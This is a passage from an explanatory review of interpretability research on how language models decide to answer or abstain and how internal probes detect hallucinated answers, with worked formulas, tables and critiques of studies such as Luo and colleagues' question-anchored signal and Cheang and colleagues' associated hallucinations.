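On their account, the model declines by default in a chat because the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates known-name and known-answer features, which inhibit both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball". Activating the known-name and known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing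 the known-answer features in the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words that suggest uncertainty.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Other models can have the opposite default. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which declined 147 of them. All 147 were about events after the training data ended, and nearly every such question mentions a year. The model declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. It confidently named the wrong winner of the best actor award at the 1968 Oscars, for example. Kazei found features associated with refusals but none that marked fabrications in general,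 and concluded that this model answers by default and abstains only when something prompts it to.

Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, did not correctly answer 487 of the questions about later events, and it declined 475 of those. Kazei groups it with Gemma 2 and Claude, which appear to decline by default, and suggests the difference comes from the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, approached the choice from the output side. Just before a model's first word, they compared the raw scores (logits) of tokens that could begin an answer with those of tokens that could begin an abstention:

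margin = highest score for starting an answer − highest score for starting an abstention

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one unanswerable question and answered it. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered in 97.6% of cases. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

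Nguyen and colleagues then identified the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most for the margin. Those favouring an answer tended to act in earlier layers, while those favouring abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. Even multiplying the abstention components' contributions by 1,000 did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

This looks like the reverse of a default refusal that known names switch off. However, the questions were different, since some had no definite answer and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. The results don't refute the account of unfamiliar names, but they make it unlikely that a single default controls every abstention.

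### Specific answers about unknown subjects

A model can respond safely to an unfamiliar name by abstaining or by giving a more general answer. Someone who knows little about the cyclist Allan Peiper could still say that he was born "in Australia", or just "in his hometown". In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) name this kind of response after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they know. When they can't do both, they retreat to a more general statement.

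They tested for such retreats in Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters with public training data. They took eight kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or where a company has its headquarters, and had another model invent a similar-sounding name to replace each subject's real one. In samples checked against the training text, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, while the median invented name occurred at most twice.

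A probe at the last token of the name distinguished real from invented subjects with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best just before the middle layers. A second probe, at the token before the answer, predicted whether the model was about to give a specific answer or a general one. The models' activity therefore carried both pieces of information needed to fall back on a general answer when a name is unfamiliar.

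The models did not retreat. In tests of the 1.4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions, both overwhelmingly gave specific answers, whether the subject was real or invented. One possible reason is that a model commits to an unfortunate first word and then has to finish the phrase. Srinivas and colleagues therefore offered complete answers and measured how unexpected the model found each one:

average surprisal = −(1/*n*) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

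Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and each *p* is the probability the model gives to one token. With logarithms to base 2, a two-token answer with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 has an average surprisal of 2. The model favours answers with lower values. The larger models favoured a wrong specific answer over a correct general one such as "a region in his country". The smallest models favoured the general answers, perhaps because these consist of common words. Adding context about the subject strengthened the preference for specific answers.

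The experiment shows a signal that the models' output did not reflect, but these are base models, which had no training in caution. They continue text, and writers rarely follow "Allan Peiper was born in" with a vague phrase like "a region in his country". The result does not establish that chat models behave the same way. The first probe's score may also overstate how well it detects familiarity, because another language model invented the names and Brzezinka's control suggests that invented names can be recognisable as such.

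### Recognising a name and knowing the fact

A known-name feature indicates that a subject is familiar, but the model may still not know the particular fact needed to answer a question. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, labeled a film as known if the model got its director and release date right, even if it got the screenwriter wrong.

Brzezinka measured the gap directly by asking each Polish model five times who each of the 42 famous athletes was. In the table, an athlete counts as correct only if all five answers passed. The strict grading also penalised answers that were cut off at the length limit. The lenient grading allowed omissions but not invented major achievements.

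| Parameters | AUROC of a probe, famous vs invented | Athletes correct, strict | Athletes correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model had almost as clear a signal of familiarity as the largest but answered far less reliably. Typical errors were false details added to a correct identification, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The models also hardly ever acted on the signal, declining to answer twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

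Texts mention a subject's name more often than its dates, which helps to explain the gap between knowing the name and knowing a date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of a famous bridge. Thousands of texts repeat its name, but only a small fraction of them give the year it opened. The study found that this gap grows as the subject becomes more prominent.

A familiar name can therefore stop a model from refusing when it should. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

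## Two sources of the truthfulness signal: the question and the answer

A probe that rates "Columbia" as correct could be relying on the word itself or on information that attention has carried over from the question. Luo and colleagues tried to find out which in a paper posted in January 2026 and published that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Luo and colleagues tested twelve models: six base models from the Llama and Mistral families, four chat versions of models from those families, and two Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. The questions came from PopQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). They measured how much the probe's result depended on attention to the question. Then they blocked that attention, swapped the subject of the question, and finally removed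 the question.

### Two peaks in the saliency scores

A saliency score estimates how much the attention between two positions matters to the probe:

saliency = | attention weight × (change in loss ÷ change in attention weight) |

The ratio is a derivative, so it describes the effect of a very small change in the weight. If "Columbia" attends to "South Carolina" with a weight of 0.2 and the derivative is −3, the score is 0.6. If the derivative is zero, the score is zero however strongly the answer attends to the question. Luo and colleagues averaged the scores over all heads in a layer. They measured the flow from the exact question tokens to the exact answer tokens and the total flow out of the exact question tokens.

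The scores for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions formed two peaks, one near zero and one clearly higher. Luo and colleagues inferred that the probe depends on the question for some answers but hardly uses it for others.

The formula allows another explanation for the peak near zero. The loss is −log of the probability that the probe gives to the true label. Let *s* be the probe's raw score, *p* the probability of "correct" that it yields, and *y* the true label (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). The derivative then has two factors:

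change in loss ÷ change in weight = (*p* − *y*) × (change in *s* ÷ change in weight)

Suppose attention to the question has the same effect on *s* for two correct answers, but the probe gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.60. The factor *p* − *y* is −0.01 for the first and −0.40 for the second, so their saliency differs by a factor of forty. A score near zero may only mean that the probe's prediction was close to the label, even if that prediction depended on the question. The two peaks were a good reason to run an experiment, but they do not establish that the truthfulness signal has two sources.

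### Cutting off the question

For the main experiment, Luo and colleagues recomputed the hidden states of each answer with the exact question tokens blocked, then ran the same probe on the new hidden state. They classed the answer as question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed, from "correct" to "hallucination" or the reverse, and as answer-anchored if it stayed the same. For example, with invented numbers, an answer whose probability of "correct" falls from 0.92 to 0.20 is question-anchored, and one whose probability moves from 0.10 to 0.12 is answer-anchored.

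The probabilities of the question-anchored answers shifted substantially, while those of the answer-anchored ones stayed nearly the same, whichever layer the probe used. The pattern was similar in base, chat and reasoning models, and it held for probes at the token just before the exact answer, the last token of the exact answer, and the final token of the whole reply. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens instead had much smaller effects, which were similar in the two groups.

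Luo and colleagues defined the groups by whether the verdict changed, so some difference between them is inevitable, though the definition doesn't guarantee how large it is. The definition also depends on a cut-off. An answer whose probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as question-anchored after a change of 4 points, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.55 counts as answer-anchored despite a change of 44. Such large changes are probably rare in the answer-anchored group, since its probabilities hardly moved on average, but some of the changed verdicts could reflect trivial changes in probability.

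Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, found that many flips in a similar experiment involved verdicts near the cut-off. They built correctness detectors for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 from hidden states, token probabilities, attention patterns and the sizes of each layer's additions, then neutralised one kind of input at a time. In eleven of the twelve comparisons that left the hidden states intact, 72% to 100% of the flips occurred where the remaining inputs gave a probability between roughly 27% and 73%. But neutralising the hidden states could overturn a verdict at any level of confidence. Luo and colleagues also manipulate hidden states, so their experiment may produce many large changes too, but they do not report how many of their flips were near the cut-off. Ranking answers by the change in the probe's raw score would avoid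 using a cut-off.

The block also covers only part of the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes how, in models that process both images and text, a question's content can leak past a knockout through the tokens in between. Luo and colleagues largely prevent this by applying their block to every later token, but the rest of the question stays readable and can be informative. One example in their instructions to GPT-4o asks which James Cameron film was in production between 2007 and 2009. The exact tokens include Cameron's name and the words for a film he directed, but not the dates. An answer could therefore count as answer-anchored because the probe is using information from the dates. PopQA's short question templates leave much less information outside the exact tokens.

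### Swapping the subject and removing the question

In a further test, Luo and colleagues replaced the exact question tokens with those of another, randomly selected question. For instance, if "South Carolina" becomes "Norway", "Columbia" is no longer correct, and a probe that depends on whether the answer fits the question should change its prediction. They used only answers that were originally correct, so that the swap would introduce an error. In their main results, where they swapped the subject, the probe's prediction flipped much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones.

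In both groups, replacing random tokens flipped the verdict less often than replacing the exact question tokens. So the verdict on an answer-anchored answer can still depend somewhat on the question. It stays the same when the subject is hidden but sometimes changes when the subject is replaced with a different one.

In the last test, Luo and colleagues ran the model on its answer alone and gave the hidden state to the probe. Again, the probe's probabilities changed substantially for question-anchored answers and very little for answer-anchored ones. The researchers concluded that the answer itself contains the evidence behind the answer-anchored signal.

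This cut is more thorough than the knockout because no dates or other words are left over. But the answer may repeat the question. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o also include the question "Who invented the telephone?" with the wrong answer "The telephone was invented by Thomas Edison in the 19th century." Without the question, this answer is still a complete claim, and the model can process it using whatever it has stored about the telephone. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked on complete statements of this kind. The verdict on such an answer could stay the same because the model recalls the facts about the subject again from the answer's wording. The signal would then be answer-anchored by definition, but that would not mean the model lacks stored knowledge.

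How often this happens depends on how long the answers are and which token the probe uses. In the reply that begins "It is Columbia", the words "South Carolina" appear only later, in the names of the State House and the university, so a probe at the final token can use them but a probe at "Columbia" cannot.

### Accuracy, popularity and "I don't know"

Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored answers were correct significantly more often than answer-anchored ones. On PopQA, question-anchored answers also tended to concern more popular subjects, while answer-anchored answers more often concerned long-tail ones. The popularity comparison covered four base models from the Llama and Mistral families.

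They also compared the groups' "I-don't-know rate" by giving each model only the question and telling it to output "YES" if it could answer correctly with high confidence and "NO" otherwise. Like accuracy, expressed confidence was higher on the questions behind question-anchored answers. The rate does not measure abstention in normal use, because the study excluded refusals.

On their interpretation, the question-anchored signal dominates when a model has the knowledge it needs, and the signal comes from patterns in the model's own output when it doesn't. All three comparisons fit this interpretation, but they are not independent of one another. Models answer more accurately about popular subjects and may also be more confident about them, so anything that separates correct answers from wrong ones will also tend to separate the groups defined by popularity and stated confidence.

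### Predicting the route

Luo and colleagues trained a second probe on the original hidden states, without blocking, to predict whether an answer was question-anchored or answer-anchored. The table shows its AUROC at the layer that worked best for detecting hallucinations.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
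| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The route is therefore fairly predictable, and Luo and colleagues built detectors that use this predictability. They describe the result as "self-awareness" because the model's internal states contain information about which signal the model is using.

Whether an answer takes the question-anchored or answer-anchored route depends partly on the probe, its layer and its cut-off, none of which the model has access to. The same answer can be question-anchored for a probe at layer 10 and answer-anchored for one at layer 20. The second probe may be detecting something simpler that correlates with the route, such as the subject's popularity. In Brzezinka's study, hidden states separate famous names from obscure ones almost perfectly, so a probe could easily use popularity as a clue.

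There is also no evidence that the models use the information. When Luo and colleagues showed Llama 3 8B its own answers and asked whether they were true, its responses had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56 across the four datasets. The ordinary probe on the same model's hidden states reached 0.70 to 0.89.

### An explanation with only one source

The flip rule could create much of this pattern even if answers contained no evidence of their own. Suppose a probe detects only whether the answer matches the question, and returns "hallucination" whenever it finds no match. With the question cut off, it never finds a match, so it always returns "hallucination". Its rating therefore flips only for answers it originally rated correct.

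Now take 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and a probe that is right about 80% of each half.

| Original verdict | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy of the group | After the cut | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 400 | 100 | 80% | Flips | Question-anchored |
| "Hallucination" | 100 | 400 | 20% | Stays the same | Answer-anchored |

The question-anchored and answer-anchored groups differ in accuracy by 60 points, although the truthfulness signal has only one source. Their subjects also differ in popularity. If the subjects of correct answers average 50,000 page views and those of wrong answers average 5,000, the question-anchored group averages 41,000 and the answer-anchored group averages 14,000.

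Most of Luo and colleagues' other experiments would also give the same results. Removing the whole question would again make the probe return "hallucination", so the answer-anchored verdicts would stay the same. The subject swap used only correct answers, which in this example's answer-anchored group are the 100 that the probe had misjudged as hallucinations. Giving them a random subject should not change that verdict. The random-token controls show that not every disturbance changes the probe's verdict, but they do not rule out a default verdict, because hiding a word such as "the" would not hide the match between "South Carolina" and "Columbia".

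Two results count against the strict version of this explanation, in which the route is just the original verdict. First, a second probe on the same kind of hidden state predicted the route with an AUROC of only 0.75. If the strict version were true, the prediction should have been almost perfect, because a probe's verdict is a simple function of the hidden state. Limited training data would cause some errors, but probably not enough to lower the AUROC that far. Second, swapping the subject flipped some answer-anchored verdicts, and did so more often than swapping random tokens. Under the strict version, all of those verdicts were already "hallucination", and a wrong subject should not have changed them.

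A weaker version, in which the default decides most cases but not all, survives both objections. It also fits the results for the token just before the exact answer, such as "is" in "It is Columbia". The hidden state there cannot contain "Columbia", because the model has not yet written it. When the key words of the question are also blocked, the state contains little that could distinguish this answer from any other. Luo and colleagues still report the same division into two groups at this position. A default verdict would produce this division, which cannot come from evidence in the name "Columbia". In longer replies, though, earlier words might supply some evidence.

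Knowing the direction of the flips would help test the default explanation, but the plots leave it unclear because the paper doesn't specify which verdict's probability they show. The plotted question-anchored probabilities fall by tens of points. If they are for one fixed verdict, such as "correct", then most flips go the same way, as the default explanation predicts. If they are for whichever verdict the probe originally gave, every flip lowers the probability by definition, whatever its direction.

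Luo and colleagues also do not report any results separately for answers that the probe originally rated correct and answers that it rated wrong. Without this breakdown, we cannot tell how much of the accuracy gap comes from a default verdict and how much from a second source.

### Tests that would decide

The simplest test is to remove the question and count how many verdicts flip, separately for answers the probe first rated correct and those it first rated hallucinated. If the probe defaults to "hallucination" without the question, almost all the answers it rated correct should flip. If, say, 150 of the 500 in the example kept their "correct" verdict, and most of them really were correct, the probe would have to be getting its evidence from something other than the question.

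A more sensitive test is to calculate the AUROC for all the answers after the cut. A probe that only returns a default would score about 0.5, so a clearly higher score would show that some information about correctness survives. A new probe trained on the hidden states from the blocked runs would be best, because the original was not trained on such states and might miss a signal that is there.

This test needs to include all the answers, because the answer-anchored group consists of answers whose verdicts did not change. If the probe was right about 80% of them before the cut, it is right about exactly 80% of them afterwards, so that agreement is not evidence of a second source. The answer-only test has a milder form of the same problem. It starts with answers whose verdicts stayed the same without the question's key words, and shows that they also stay the same without the rest of the question.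 The verdicts could have changed, since the model processes the answer in a new context, but it is not very surprising that they didn't.

Neither test would show whether the surviving information concerns the particular answer or just the difficulty of the question, because an answer can reveal what kind of question it belongs to even when the question is removed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a probe ranks a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question. Since both answers share a question, its difficulty cannot help the probe. The study covers models that run the same layers repeatedly, and it uses reasoning problems rather than recall. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a measure of question difficulty in comparisons between different questions, but they still separated correct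 from incorrect answers to the same question.

The same design would suit Luo and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could sample several answers to each question, remove the question, and check whether a probe still ranks the correct answers above the wrong ones. If it did, and the answers didn't restate the question, that would be strong evidence for an answer-anchored signal.

### What the question contributes

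If the probe's prediction flips when the question is cut off, the prediction depended on the question, but the flip doesn't show how. The probe may be detecting whether "Columbia" fits "the capital of South Carolina", or it may have learned that models usually get questions about state capitals right.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that the second possibility inflates many published results. On the ParaRel dataset, Llama 3 8B's success rate was very high in some subject areas and very low in others, so a probe can score well by recognising the subject area without detecting what the model knows in a particular case. The form of the question can also help a probe predict success. A model has at least an even chance on a question with two options, and HotpotQA, one of Luo and colleagues' four datasets,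 includes such questions.

Seo and colleagues propose to measure the model's own contribution by subtraction:

contribution of the model's own state ≈ score with all information − score with question information only

If a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and the question alone would give 0.72, subtracting the question's contribution leaves only 0.08. This is an approximation, because it assumes that the two contributions add. The subtraction is applied only to predictions made before the model answers, because a probe with access to the answer could be doing something closer to reading comprehension.

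In an experiment with small models, Kazei found that hidden states added very little to prompt features for predicting correct answers. A hidden-state probe did 2.4 points better than the best predictor that used only features of the prompt, including the category of the question, but 2.5 points worse within the category of obscure facts. Neither difference was larger than the variation between repetitions of the test. Hidden states helped more in predicting whether a model would refuse or fabricate, where they improved on the prompt features by 7.4 points.

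Luo and colleagues' subject swap is inconclusive, because a new subject changes both how well the question matches the answer and how difficult the question is. The question-anchored signal may therefore partly reflect how easy the question is. It may also reflect how strong an association is rather than whether it is true, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues about internal signals in general.

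An internal signal can also mean different things on different sets of questions. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 clusters and compared their activity in truthful and hallucinated answers. A cluster for identifying countries was more active in hallucinated answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but more active in truthful answers on direct factual questions. This supports the general idea that hallucinations don't all look alike inside a model, but it is not a replication, since Sun and colleagues did not separate the question's contribution from the answer's.

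### What an answer could reveal by itself

A genuine answer-anchored signal, if one exists, could come from several kinds of evidence, including invented names. If a model answered that "Halvard Kessler" directed a film, the name might activate the same unknown-name features as it would in a question. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) shows that probes at individual answer tokens can detect fabricated names, dates and similar details in long answers. Simple probes had AUROCs of about 0.85 and 0.87 for the study's two main models, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 for the entropy of the model's predictions. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short trivia answers, so they were not limited to spotting fabricated details. However, these probes had access to the question through attention.

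Low-probability wording is another possible source of the signal. Luo and colleagues tested a detector that uses only the lowest raw score (logit) the model gave to any exact answer token. On PopQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama 3 8B and 0.87 for Mistral 7B v0.3, almost the same as the probe's 0.89 and 0.87. A single low-scoring token in a name is apparently a good sign of a wrong answer there. On Natural Questions, the same detector scored only 0.57 and 0.54, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 for the probe. These scores depend on the question as well as the answer, but the model's uncertainty might still affect the wording.

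A probe could also learn which answers are typical guesses. Some answers, such as "red" to a question about colour, are right fairly often whatever the subject is. If models are better at questions that ask for a person's name than at those that ask for a nationality, or the reverse, the kind of answer is also a clue to whether it is correct. These patterns would help the probe predict correctness within a dataset but would not reveal much about whether the model knew the particular fact.

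Finally, the form of the answer can be enough to predict whether it is correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from premises. Ten visible features of the text, such as length, format and completeness, predicted correctness better than hidden-state probes did. Under strict grading, the AUROC for a model with 4 billion parameters was 0.95 for the visible features and 0.82 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. Wrong answers to factual questions are usually complete and fluent, so these numbers probably don't carry over to them. Probes on factual answers should still be compared with visible features, because an answer-anchored signal is only worth reading from inside the model if it adds information that the text doesn't provide.

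Liu and colleagues compared their detector, which uses the model's internal activity, with classifiers that use the text of factual questions and their answers. They trained the classifiers on three multi-hop datasets, then tested them on new questions from those datasets and on three other datasets. The best text classifier was nearly as good as the detector on the familiar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.84. It scored 0.85 against 0.92 on PopQA and 0.77 against 0.87 on TriviaQA, neither of which was used in training. The internal activity therefore contained information that the text classifier could not extract, and the detector's advantage was largest where superficial patterns from training no longer applied.

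They also tested which tokens the detector needed by setting its inputs from either the question tokens or the answer tokens to zero, retraining it, and measuring the AUROC. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B without supporting documents.

| Inputs available to the detector | Multi-hop datasets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer tokens | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
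| Answer tokens only | 0.837 | 0.920 | 0.818 | 0.882 |
| Question tokens only | 0.831 | 0.911 | 0.803 | 0.842 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer, since removing the answer tokens lowers the detector's performance most, but the drop is small. The question tokens alone give an AUROC of 0.91 on PopQA, although their hidden states cannot contain anything about the answer. (The detector does get some information about the answer, because its inputs include how much attention each question token receives from it.) This fits the view that much of what detectors pick up is the model's familiarity with the subject or the difficulty of the question. The high scores for the answer tokens are not evidence of an answer-anchored signal, because attention has already carried information from the question to them. Liu and colleagues say their results show where a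 detector can read correctness, not where the model computes it.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers from existing datasets, which the models had not written themselves. On TruthfulQA, each question appeared with one correct and one incorrect answer, so the difficulty of the question could not distinguish them. Linear probes still separated them with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92. On FEVER, a set of true and false claims without any question, the probes reached 0.92 to 0.96. Since a model can carry a truthfulness signal about an answer it did not produce, the signal does not have to be a trace of how the model arrived at the answer. The FEVER result also shows that a complete claim can be enough without a question, which supports the concern about answers that restate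 the question.

The test sets contained only 80 items each, and people or other models had written the wrong answers, which may differ in style from a model's own mistakes. Aiersilan also did not test the TruthfulQA answers without their questions, which would show how much of the signal comes from the answers alone. Because the model wrote none of these answers, the result could not depend on traces of its own attempt to recall the fact.

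## Wrong answers that come from recall

A language model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but it probably didn't fabricate the answer. Obama taught law in Chicago and began his political career there, so many texts mention him and the city together. The same association would give the right answer if the prompt asked where he taught law.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues call this kind of error an associated hallucination. They contrast it with an unassociated hallucination, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston when the model knows nothing about her. Their claim is that a model produces associated hallucinations in the same way as correct answers. Hidden states would then show that the model recalled something, but not that it recalled the wrong thing. (Their example of a correct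 answer is that Obama "studied in the city of Chicago". He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so people seem to make associated errors too.)

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Obama's birthplace is only an illustration. Cheang and colleagues used prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, because each of these facts has a single checkable answer that is hard to guess. They took the facts from Wikidata and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 each complete 12,293 prompts. They accepted an answer if it matched the reference, and used a larger model to judge the rest.

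They then blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If *P* is the distribution before the block, *Q* the distribution after it and *M* the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

divergence = ½ × sum of *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ × sum of *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers. If the block lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.53. If it lowers the probability from 50% to 40%, the divergence is 0.007.

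Wrong answers whose divergence was above the average for correct answers counted as associated hallucinations, and the rest as unassociated ones.

| Class | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations therefore made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend heavily on the threshold, which is high. If three correct answers had divergences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the threshold would be their average, 0.4. A wrong answer at 0.35 would then count as unassociated, although it depended on the subject more than two of the three correct answers did. The unassociated class probably includes some errors with a moderate link to the subject.

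Even when a model's answer depends strongly on a person's name, the model may not have stored anything about that person. A Turkish surname alone can make a model favour Turkish first names for the person's father.

### Similar processing and similar hidden states

Cheang and colleagues compared the three classes by interfering with each of the usual recall steps. They corrupted the subject's hidden states, blocked attention from the last token to the subject, and corrupted the last token's hidden states. The interventions that disrupted correct answers also disrupted associated hallucinations, at similar layers, but had much less effect on unassociated hallucinations.

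The researchers acknowledge that the attention result follows from how they defined the classes. They treat the other two interventions as independent confirmation, but the one on the subject's hidden states is only partly independent. Information from those states reaches the answer through attention, so answers selected because they depend on attention to the subject should also depend on those states.

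Measurements without intervention are more informative. One is the norm, or length, of the subject's hidden state, which tends to be larger for names that appear often in training. For Llama, the average norm was nearly the same in associated hallucinations as in correct answers at every layer. It was lower in unassociated hallucinations, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. Early MLPs also responded less strongly to the subjects of unassociated hallucinations. A smaller share of the MLP's internal activity lay along the directions that its output matrix amplifies most, which suggests the model had not learned much about the names.

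In the middle layers, attention added a large vector from the subject to the last token for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and a smaller one for unassociated hallucinations. This result counts against an earlier proposal to treat strong attention to the subject as a sign that an answer is factual.

The hidden states at the last token differed in a related way. In early layers, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles) between states of the same class was about 0.9 for all three classes, since the prompts share their wording. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. The states diverge when the subject contributes a lot, but stay close to what the template alone would produce when it contributes little.

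Cheang and colleagues also tested whether the classes form separate clusters. For each hidden state, the silhouette coefficient compares the average distance *a* to its own class with the average distance *b* to the other class:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

For Llama, the average was 0.40 when comparing unassociated hallucinations with correct answers, and 0.002 when comparing associated ones. The associated hallucinations and the correct answers therefore don't form separate clusters. A probe might still distinguish them, because it needs only one useful direction among thousands, and that direction may have little effect on distances in the full space.

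### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues trained such probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one class, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tried the answer's probability and the subject's Wikipedia page views as simple scores. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| Information used | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
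| Subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the best probe reached 0.63 on associated hallucinations and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Checking whether a model answers consistently when asked five times did no better, scoring about 0.62 and 0.84 for both models. A strong wrong association tends to produce the same wrong answer every time.

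An AUROC of 0.69 is poor for a detector but clearly above chance. Page views and answer probability carried no useful information about the same errors, so the hidden states must contain something related to correctness besides the subject's fame and the model's confidence. These results support the claim in the paper's subtitle that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, but not the stronger claim that they reflect only recall.

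They do show how a good overall score can mislead. Because AUROC compares pairs of answers, a detector's score on mixed errors is the average of its scores on each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. With Llama's mix of 16% associated and 84% unassociated hallucinations, the best scores in the table would combine to

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89

This is optimistic because it combines two separately trained probes, and training on a mixture of errors gave worse results. But it means a detector can have an excellent AUROC on a typical set of factual questions while being nearly useless for one error in six.

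### More associated errors for popular subjects

Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by page views. For the least popular group, Llama's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated hallucinations and 94% unassociated hallucinations. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Most errors about the most popular people were still unassociated, but associated errors were far more common than in the least popular group.

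Now imagine a detector that catches every unassociated hallucination and nothing else, applied to 1,000 questions from each group.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated, missed | Unassociated, caught | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 520 | 140 | 340 | 660 | 140 (21%) |
| Least popular | 50 | 10 | 940 | 60 | 10 (17%) |

Without the detector, 48% of the answers about popular subjects and 95% of those about obscure subjects would be wrong. The detector removes most of that difference, but it does so by rejecting nearly all the answers about obscure subjects. Someone who sees only the accepted answers would encounter 14 times as many errors about popular people. (The two error rates are too close to rank, because the original percentages are rounded. The rate for obscure subjects could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%.)

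This also makes popularity less useful as a warning sign. A system that flags only obscure names would miss these errors, and people probably ask about well-known subjects more often.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues also tried refusal tuning, which trains the model itself to decline. They trained one copy of Llama to refuse on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations and to keep 1,000 correct answers unchanged. For a second copy, they replaced the unassociated hallucinations with associated ones.

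After training, the first copy refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. So the training taught it to distinguish weak recall from strong recall, and it treated associated hallucinations like correct answers.

The second copy refused 33% of questions of the kind it had trained on, and 23.5% of questions that led to unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues think the hidden states behind associated hallucinations vary too much to share a pattern the model could learn. But they trained for a single pass over 2,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so more training might work better.

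### Two tests that block the question

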